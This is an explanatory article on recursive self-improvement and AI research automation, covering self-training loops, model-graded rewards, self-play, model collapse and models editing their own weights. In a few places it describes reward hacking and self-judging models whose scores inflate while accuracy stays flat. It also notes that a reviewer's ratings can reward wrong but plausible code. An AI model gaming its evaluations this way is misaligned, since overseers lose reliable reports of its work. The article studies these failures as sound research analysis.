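# Using AI to supervise and improve AI: recursive self-improvement as an engineering practice

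## What it means for AI to improve AI, and when that becomes recursive

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a successor that is better at building successors, and this repeats over several generations. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects that argument to the present debate, which is about AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision.

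For most of the decades since, the argument was about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Parts of the loop are now ordinary engineering. Language models write training examples for other models, grade answers, edit the software in which other models run, and produce much of the code at the companies that develop them. Handing AI research and engineering work to AI systems, to any degree, is broadly called AI research automation. Only some of this work could count as recursive, and knowing how a model is made helps to identify which parts.

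### From raw text to a working agent

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run the network on a very large body of books, web pages and source code and adjust the weights so that it better predicts how each passage continues. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant.

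Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant, in three steps (summarised in Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *What Improves, Who Drives It*). The model first learned to imitate good answers. A second model then learned to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning made the first model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Training for later reasoning models relies more on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

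Developers then put a harness around the model, consisting of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it work over many steps as an agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a simple case in which a controlling program builds a prompt, gets a candidate answer from the model, checks it against tests, and either returns it or tries again.

Laboratories run evaluations at all of these stages and use the scores to decide which version of the weights to keep, which edits to the harness to accept and which model to release. Some scores come from a verifier, a check that does not depend on a model's judgment, such as a unit test or a proof checker. Others come from a judge model, which grades or compares model outputs. An AI system could in principle contribute to any part of this process, including the text for pretraining, the examples and rewards for post-training, the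 harness, the evaluator, the training software and the choice of what to try next.

### Five scales of improvement

The smallest thing an AI system can improve is a single answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model drafts a response, criticises the draft and rewrites it. The model's weights don't change, so the next user starts from the same model. The gains are also limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than fidelity to the original. It also cites an earlier finding that models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse.

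One level up, a model can help change weights. STaR, a training method, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains the model on them. It then repeats the cycle with the updated model. Everyone who uses the model afterwards benefits.

An agent can also change its own software while the weights stay fixed. This software, called the harness, is mostly text files that the agent can read and edit like any others. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

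The fourth scale is the code and hardware on which training runs. In November 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed a video that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had produced for investors. Tom Brown, a co-founder, said in the video that bringing up a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that the company's Mythos model got Claude running on its first AMD chips in three days with almost no human intervention. Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. Brown was addressing prospective shareholders, so some salesmanship is likely. Such a port doesn't itself make a model more capable, but it gives the company more kinds of chips on which to train and run the next one.

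At the largest scale, the system being improved is a whole research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of its coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. One effect was that fewer researchers attended the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for people whose experiments had broken. One team stopped holding the sessions and used the time for other improvements.

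Credit for an improvement gets harder to assign as the scale grows. When an AI revises an answer, anyone can compare the two drafts, but in a research organisation the AI's contribution is mixed with the work of hundreds of people and the effect of a growing stock of chips.

### Three tests for recursion

Liu and colleagues give the name "improver" to the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, as distinct from the thing under change. They write one round of improvement as

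$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where X is the thing under change at version k, Φ is the feedback about it, and I is the improver. In ordinary training X gets better while I stays the same: the engineers and their algorithm are no cleverer after the run than before it. Recursion requires that the change to X also alters I.

That yields three tests. The change must persist beyond the task that prompted it. The changed system must take part in the next round of improvement. And it must show a gain by doing its part of that round better than its predecessor did. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, defines this gain more precisely. Recursive gain is positive when a system helps build a successor that can make a further advance of similar size with less work than the system itself would need, or a bigger advance with the same resources and information. He counts a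 process as recursive self-improvement only if the gain stays positive over several generations, with every system helping to build its successor.

General capability and speed are also easy to confuse with recursive gain. An agent may fix more bugs than its predecessor and still be no better at redesigning itself, so Liu and colleagues treat a better agent and a better improver as separate findings. Progress can also speed up while each comparable advance takes more work, simply because more work goes in. Sunehag points to GitHub, the code-hosting site, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved code changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Whose work is counted also matters, because if machines take over from people, human effort per improvement can fall while total computation per improvement rises. A laboratory in that position would speed up but show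 no recursive gain by Sunehag's criterion.

A model that revises its own essay fails the persistence test because the revision improves the essay without changing the model. Saving the essay does not change this unless someone trains a model on it or the agent keeps it as a note that guides later work.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Suppose programmers add a new optimisation to a compiler's source code. They compile that source with the old compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. This produces a compiler that does the same job faster. The change persists, and the changed program has helped make its successor. But another pass produces the same machine code, because the translation rules are the same, so the speed-up happens only once. The compiler translates faster but is no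 better at inventing optimisations, so the programmers still have to do that. The writer Ted Chiang has compared AI to such a compiler, which can improve itself only so far.

The case that matters in practice is a model that writes the code that trains its successor. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as having helped to engineer itself. In an account quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), OpenAI made the more modest claim that the model built on research projects that had lasted months or years across the company, and that Codex was accelerating those projects. Persistence is clear here, and there is also participation if the new model works on the next one. Establishing gain requires comparing how well the old and new models make the same improvement under the same conditions.

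Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports one such measurement. With every release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The essay warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The later model is still clearly better at this one task, but the comparison does not show why. Later models would also score higher if people had done all the work of building them, and the gain is recursive only to the extent that earlier models contributed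 to that work.

### From proof to testing

Early theorists imagined a more deliberate machine than any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", in a 2007 chapter excerpted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). He expected true recursion to appear only after such a system had gained general intelligence and a good deal of understanding.

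The most exact version came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specifies starts with a program in two parts. One part is an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one. The other searches for proofs, and it has axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own starting code and a utility function. Typically the utility is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

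$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = now}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its surroundings, r(τ) the reward at step τ, T the end of the machine's life, and E the average over the ways the surroundings might react. The searcher generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it has a proof that making the rewrite now brings higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone includes the option to keep searching for a better rewrite, so a rewrite that passes also has higher utility than waiting. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that each self-change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the resources available.

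The need for proof also limits the Gödel machine, which nobody has fully built. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and some of those may concern useful rewrites. The machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power, and with realistic resources it must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. For a modern neural network, the problem arises before the search for a proof, because nobody can write down axioms that would imply that a given training run makes the model more helpful.

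Testing took the place of proof. An engineer or an agent makes a change, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if the score goes up. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof with benchmark results. Testing allows improvements that work for reasons nobody can demonstrate, which in deep learning is most of them. But it gives up the guarantee that a proof provides wherever its axioms hold. A test covers only the tasks in it, and a change can raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking. Chen and colleagues rank the signals available for judging a change, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order, with self-training working in code and mathematics, where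 a program can check the answer, and degrading where none can.

### What changes, and who checks the change

Because so much depends on validation, Chen and colleagues sort the literature by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. The papers they cover date from 2024 to 2026, and 74% appeared in 2026.

| Category in the survey | What improves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Answers, harness, memory, or weights adjusted during use | 393 |
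| Training-time self-iteration | Weights, through data or rewards the system generates | 340 |
| Self-evaluation | The judges, verifiers and scoring rubrics | 318 |
| Auto research | The research process and the algorithms it discovers | 139 |
| Foundations, limits and safety | (theory and criticism) | 60 |

Single answers and agent software are in the same category here because both change while the system is in use. The evaluator has its own category, although some form of evaluation happens at all five scales.

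The survey's other axis is the degree of loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a test suite or reward model supplies the signal automatically, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the papers keep a human on the loop and study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Very little published work studies the open-ended kind, in which the system would also rewrite the criteria for judging improvement.

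A single annotator classified the survey's papers, largely by keyword rules, and about one in seven of the 379 papers from a supplementary search were off topic. A more serious limitation is that the survey covers only what laboratories publish, and the most advanced loops probably run inside companies that publish selectively.

### Has it begun?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement had begun. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", while Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet". Both companies were using AI heavily to build AI, and they disagreed almost entirely because they defined the term differently. OpenAI's document applied it wherever AI accelerates AI development, whereas Anthropic reserved it for a system that could design and develop its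 own successor fully autonomously.

Other writers are also split between a loose and a strict sense of the term. Willison uses the loose one, "when AI systems help train their successors", by which recursive self-improvement is several years old. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) allows that it "may already be underway" with humans still in the loop. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) requires the absence of human guidance, so it describes the laboratories as only coming close. By September OpenAI was using the term more strictly, writing of progress "toward" RSI and saying that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. On the same day, *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist Pachocki (2026), predicted that the current pace could carry on "into recursive self-improvement", which places it in the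 future. Clark accepts both senses in his newsletter and, as Cunningham records, names them separately. In the "maximalist" version a system designs its own successor, and in the "prosaic" one the productivity of the laboratories compounds.

The three tests separate whether people take part from whether the gains recur, which neither usage does. An automated pipeline could produce new models without human involvement, each no better at improving AI than the last. It would meet the strict definition without being recursive in any interesting way. Conversely, people could keep choosing every research direction while each generation of models sped up the rest of the work. Anthropic's essay argues that acceleration could compound in this second way even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, with staff setting the direction and Claude doing the rest.

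Salvaggio raises a related question about what the "self" in the phrase refers to. If it means the weights of one model, then the harness, the chips and the staff are all outside help. If it means the laboratory, then a company that hires better engineers is improving itself too. To avoid this ambiguity, Sunehag proposes fixing the boundary of the system before making any comparison and keeping it there. With the boundary around a leading laboratory and its models, persistence and participation were in place by 2026, since each new model is used to develop the next. Gain is disputed, and settling the dispute means measuring how much work each further improvement requires.

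## Training models on data that models write and grade

Most ways a model helps train itself or a successor are variations on one loop. A model writes many answers to each problem in a set. A filter discards the bad answers or scores every answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make the answers that survived or scored well more likely. Because the change is in the weights, it persists when the updated model writes the next batch. Whether the rounds build on one another depends mostly on the filter.

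### What the filter adds

On average a model learns nothing from an unfiltered sample of its own answers, which only show what it already does. The new information comes from the filter. Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that the filter passes every right answer along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of right answers in the kept data is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,f}$$

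If 200 of 1,000 answers are right, p = 0.2. A strict filter with f = 0.05 keeps those 200 and lets in 40 of the 800 wrong answers, so 83% of the kept data is right. A leaky filter with f = 0.5 keeps the same 200 but lets in 400 wrong answers, so only a third of the kept data is right. If the retrained model is right as often as the data it learned from, which is a generous assumption, the second round of kept data is 99% right with the strict filter and 50% right with the leaky one.

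| Filter | Model at the start | Kept data, round 1 | Kept data, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.05 | 20% right | 83% right | 99% right |
| f = 0.5 | 20% right | 33% right | 50% right |
| f = 0.5, then 0.9 | 20% right | 33% right | 36% right |

Even the leaky filter helps in this example. Each round multiplies the ratio of wrong answers to right ones by f, so the ratio approaches zero if f stays constant at any value below 1. But f often rises, because the wrong answers that get through are the kind the filter misses, and a model trained on them learns to write more of them. In the last row, f rises to 0.9 in the second round, and that round brings almost no improvement. Real filters also reject some right answers, and if they reject right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, the share of wrong answers grows with each round.

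The formula averages over problems, so it doesn't show a second limit. A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the kept data, however strict the filter is. The training set therefore fills up with problems the model could already solve at least some of the time.

The loop works when checking an answer is more reliable than producing one, a difference researchers call the gap between generating and verifying. With a proof checker the gap is very large, since finding a proof may take days and checking it takes seconds, with almost no errors. For a research plan the gap may be small, and it is hard to measure because nobody has an answer key for research plans.

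### Checking answers with a program

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its standard form for reasoning in language models. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, about ten worked examples to start, then kept only the attempts whose final answer matched the answer key. Each round restarted from the original pretrained weights to avoid overfitting, so only the data carried over between rounds.

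To train on problems the model never solved, STaR adds a step called rationalization. The model gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The training example then omits the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the finished model scored within half a point of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization hardly helped, and by the end the training data still covered only 28.7% of the problems.

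Checking answers against a key does not check the reasoning behind them. A random guess on a five-choice question is right 20% of the time, so bad reasoning passes this filter at least that often. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to get more varied attempts, but more of the right answers then came from wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the model's working degenerated into nonsense. The method did not work at all on the weakest models, such as GPT-2, which failed to bootstrap even on addition.

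Reinforcement learning has largely replaced this keep-or-discard scheme. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above average and lowers that of the rest. The model therefore also learns from failures, which STaR discarded. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training its large model R1-Zero this way raised its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The model was rewarded only for a right answer in the right format.

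Training can still be unstable even with a sound check. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research describes a study by Lin of reinforcement learning on code, where the reward came from a genuine pass-or-fail check. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. Penalties that kept the model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. In the terms of the worked example, f was low throughout, and the training algorithm caused the collapse.

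### Letting a model do the grading

Most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against an answer key. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first prominent attempt to have a model judge the answers instead. In the first stage, a model answers provocative prompts, criticises each answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model trained on those choices then scores answers during reinforcement learning. AI feedback replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still wrote the principles, and the training signal for helpfulness still came from human preferences.

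In Constitutional AI, the grader stays fixed while the assistant trains. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., Meta, 2024) used one model as both assistant and grader. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them on a five-point scale, and trained to prefer its highest-scored answer to its lowest. Because the same weights did both jobs, training on the answers could also improve the grading, and in the paper's tests it did. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a follow-up later that year, trained the grading directly by having the model compare two of its own judgments of the same answer and learn from the better one.

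These gains are harder to interpret than STaR's because a model also graded the benchmark. Both papers reported win rates on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model picks the better of two answers. Model graders tend to favour long answers, and the self-rewarding model's average answer more than doubled in length over its three versions. The follow-up still found a large gain on a version of the benchmark that corrects for length.

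The standing objection to such loops is that scores rise without the answers getting better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on the GSM8K math problems, using the answer key only to check accuracy and keeping it out of the rest of the process. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the key, and trained on its own judgments. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a run of five rounds, that share stayed near 90% and accuracy was still flat.

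Zhou also measured f directly. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start and 91% after self-play, so by the formula above the share of right answers in the kept data fell from about 29% to about 22%, hardly better than with no filter. In a control run with the same algorithm and data but the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate, which indicates that the reward was at fault.

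Better judges did not solve the problem. Judges from other model families accepted the doctored answers at rising rates, as did a judge more than three times the size. A panel of judges from three families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though its decisions had to be unanimous. Zhou's explanation is that all of these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and self-play makes answers look more plausible. If this makes each judge more likely to accept a wrong answer, it also makes a panel more likely to accept one, under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

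Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the candidate's cut the false-pass rate from 0.719 to 0.012. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so f cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7% here. When Zhou used this judge as the training reward, the false-pass rate stayed at zero. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare. A judge that cannot solve the problem is in the same position as a weak supervisor overseeing a stronger model.

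The 20% accuracy was also partly artificial, because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning to keep it low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the model's error rate, and it shrank to between 9 and 13 points when the model reasoned normally and got 76% to 88% right. The pass rate was not inflated on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model scored 89%. Drift is therefore a minor problem on tasks that a model has nearly mastered and is worst on those it usually gets wrong, which include most of the problems for which a laboratory would want a self-improving system.

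Researchers have begun trying to improve the grader itself. Chen and colleagues single out *Self-Trained Verification*, which trains the grader on the grounds that both revision at answer time and self-training stall when the grader's scores become inflated. They consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity of models grading model-written data or only moves it elsewhere.

### Models that set their own problems

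STaR and its successors still need people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, the same model gets two of these three parts and works out the third, by predicting an output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks the answer by running code.

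The proposer earns its reward by pitching the difficulty well. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer gets

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem earns no reward if it is trivial or impossible, and it earns the most if the solver manages it only occasionally. This addresses the second limit above, because the problems get harder as the model improves. The process started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way practised only on its own coding puzzles, but its combined average for code and mathematics was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

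"Zero data" is a slight exaggeration. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code in pretraining, and the Python interpreter is an external check that never gets a program's output wrong. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the interpreter by removing parts of its role. Their solver predicts what a program prints. The interpreter filters the problems, admitting only programs that run and print the same thing twice, and it is also used to reward the solver for correct answers. They could replace this correctness reward with one based on agreement, so that an answer earned the share of the solver's 16 attempts that matched it.

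Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the gate, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. When the reward was agreement, all 16 attempts settled on the same answer, whether or not it was right, and the reward was highest on the worst problems. Giving the proposer access to the true outputs sped up this collapse, apparently because clean, regular problems are the easiest to agree on. When the reward was correctness, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on details such as the order in which Python stores a set, which made the reward uninformative. In a toy language where every program has exactly one output, solvers rewarded for correctness did not collapse without the gate, but they did not clearly improve either.

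Pu and colleagues then let through a fraction of the bad problems, which is f applied to problems instead of answers. At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind did not collapse until the leak reached 40%, and the average over several benchmarks held up beyond that. A team that watched only its benchmark scores would therefore have missed the problem even at leaks well above 5%.

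### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation uses the same loop, except that a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers. A filter removes the bad ones, and a weaker model, the student, trains on the rest. One pass is often enough. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, it also fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the same test.

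The comparison explains why distillation is so common and why it cannot produce recursive self-improvement by itself. The student acquires the teacher's abilities and, in some experiments, traits that no reader could detect in the training data. It rarely becomes much more capable than the teacher, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to learn from.

One way around this is to make a stronger teacher out of the same model. In on-policy self-distillation, a technique that Chen and colleagues date to 2026, one set of weights serves as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees a reference solution or verified feedback, and the student trains to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions on the student's own attempts. This gives the student far more guidance than a single right-or-wrong score. But a teacher that knows the answer writes shorter,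 more direct text, and one study in the survey found that the student mainly picks up this style. The basic recipe consistently failed on models that reason at length because it disrupted the habits of reflection it was supposed to strengthen.

### How long the gains last

Published loops are short. The table gives results for the methods above that report a score before and after.

| Loop | Model | Benchmark | Rounds | Score |
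|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | GPT-J, 6B | CommonsenseQA | until scores stopped rising | 36.6% to 72.5% |
| STaR (2022) | GPT-J, 6B | GSM8K | 46 | 3.1% to 10.7% |
| Self-rewarding (2024) | Llama 2, 70B | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 3, the first on human-written data | 9.9%, 15.4%, 20.4% |
| Meta-rewarding (2024) | Llama 3, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 4 | 22.9% to 39.4% |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | code and mathematics average | continuous | 35.0% to 40.7% |
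| Absolute Zero (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | the same | continuous | 40.2% to 50.4% |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | the same | continuous | 40.1% to 53.3% |
| Self-judging (Zhou, 2026) | Qwen3, 4B | GSM8K without reasoning | 5 | flat |

STaR levelled off when it ran out of new problems it could solve. In Absolute Zero, the smallest model stopped improving on the kind of puzzle it generated after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones continued to improve. Pu and colleagues found a ceiling even in their stable runs, which they attributed to the proposer's limited ability to come up with anything new. Training in the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding papers ended after three and four rounds, respectively, with scores still rising, so their results show little about where the plateau is.

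None of these experiments tests whether the improved model is better at making improvements. That would require giving an early and a late version the same starting system to improve and the same budget. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four had run that comparison. Just 22% of the 90 had repeated the full loop and checked the results independently, and 60% had tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. A rising curve from a single run is weak evidence because a lucky run would produce one too.

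### Does a model's own output poison it?

The best-known argument against training models on model-written data is that it leads to model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a finite sample tends to miss them and the next model is then not trained on them. After several generations, the text degenerated. According to this argument, later models will decline in the same way if the internet fills up with model output.

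Much depends on what happens to the old data. In the *Nature* experiment each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, and the damage was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out a simple case, linear regression on noisy data. Let c be the error of the first model, trained on real data. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, fresh noise piles up and the error after n generations is

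$$E_n = c\,n$$

If every generation's data stays in the pool alongside the original, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the total, and its noise adds only 1/n² to the error:

$$E_n = c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,c$$

The error never doubles, however long the process runs. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same pattern.

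That answers the strong form of the objection, since laboratories keep their archives of human text when they train new models. But the answer is incomplete. In the second case, the error stays bounded even as real data shrinks towards zero as a share of the pool. This is hard to reconcile with a theoretical result by Zenil, reported by Chen and colleagues, that degeneration follows if the share of outside signal vanishes. The two results rest on different assumptions, and it isn't obvious which better describes a frontier model. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that nobody needs to run one, and that nobody knows how little outside grounding is enough.

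Both experiments also leave out the filter, which in the worked example means setting f to 1. Without a filter, the loop receives no new information and cannot improve. A good filter supplies that information, but it also brings back some of the narrowing in a different way. For instance, self-play proposers tend to converge on a small range of problems that earn the reward, so the solver keeps practicing on similar ones.

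### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

A different objection accepts that reinforcement learning raises scores and denies that it teaches anything. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University made the case in 2025 by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q at each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

The trained models did much better than the base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could therefore already reach nearly all of the solutions, and training made the good ones more frequent but lost some of the rare ones. In the same study, distillation did give the student model new ways of reasoning.

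A team at NVIDIA replied the same year, in *ProRL*, that such training runs had been too short and had covered too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and the pattern that Yue and colleagues described did appear in areas where the base model was already strong. The two findings are compatible if short training on familiar material mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and longer training on unfamiliar material can teach it to do new things. The longer training probably has limits. The survey cites a study of procedures that models can carry out step by step but cannot absorb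 by training on the written steps.

The distinction between adding new abilities and making existing ones more reliable matters less when training is repeated in a loop. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 tries. With 16 attempts per problem, it finds a right answer about 8% of the time, so the problem is nearly absent from the training data. If training on related problems raises the success rate to one in five, the model finds a right answer 97% of the time. By the pass@k standard it has gained no new ability, since the base model would probably have found a solution in a thousand tries. But the next round of training can use a problem that the previous round could hardly use.

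### Models that edit weights directly

In every loop so far, the model supplies only data and grades, and a fixed optimisation algorithm determines how the weights change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) gave the model a larger role. In its method, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples for itself and settings for the training run. An inner loop applies the update by ordinary gradient descent. An outer loop then tests the updated model on the task and rewards the self-edits that helped. Judging an update by its effects is more direct than grading answers, but much slower, because every candidate needs its own small training run.

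In November 2026 several groups stopped using the optimiser as well. Takehi and colleagues published the first study, and *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed it up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspected the weights of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and wrote code that changed about 0.016% of them. This raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), 93% of the small model's answers had been looping until they hit the length limit, and the edit let them finish. Takehi and colleagues concluded that such edits remove an obstacle that hides an ability but do not add missing abilities.

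The follow-up by Hu and colleagues supports this. Over 16 searches, Astra made large gains on the smallest model, including a 29-point gain on MATH-500 from changing 1,023 numbers. Two further searches with the same model and benchmark gained 5 and 27 points, so luck played a part. On a model with 9 billion weights, which got stuck much less often, an edit that scored 30 points higher in development scored 0.35 points lower on fresh problems. Astra discarded that edit, and it kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches. The largest gain also doesn't require a frontier model. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), plain gradient descent produced a loop-stopping edit within minutes from 50 of the small model's own answers. Astra's edit was still better when answers could run long, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

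In those studies a strong model edits a weak one, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and 20 chances to run itself, and blocked anything that computes a gradient. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw. Smaller models in the family failed, and the 9-billion-parameter version reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-parameter version withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted edits in the other three. On 490 held-out problems, the three edited models scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, compared with 57.2% for the unedited model.

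The paper accurately describes a model in use whose accuracy only rises over eight consecutive sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, so improvements did not accumulate over eight rounds. The software compared each edit with the original model, never with the edit then in use, and three edits in random order would show rising accuracy one time in six. The gain itself is statistically solid, and it looks like the removal of another obstacle. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop slightly larger than the rise in accuracy.

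A true second round would edit a model that an earlier edit had already improved. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports five attempts to do this on an edited model that struggled with spatial reasoning, and none improved it. After Astra's own attempt, the model scored 31 out of 128 on one test and 65 out of 200 on another, down from 34 and 69. A random change of the same size did about as well. Fan and colleagues list as future work further rounds in which the edited model would run the next session on itself.

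## Supervising a system more capable than its supervisor

The training loops in the previous section worked when the filter was reliable, and the most reliable filters were programs. When no program can check the work, a person or a model has to judge it, and the judgments are useful for training only if the judge can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably say whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. Training on the reviewer's ratings would then reward code that looks right, even when it is wrong.

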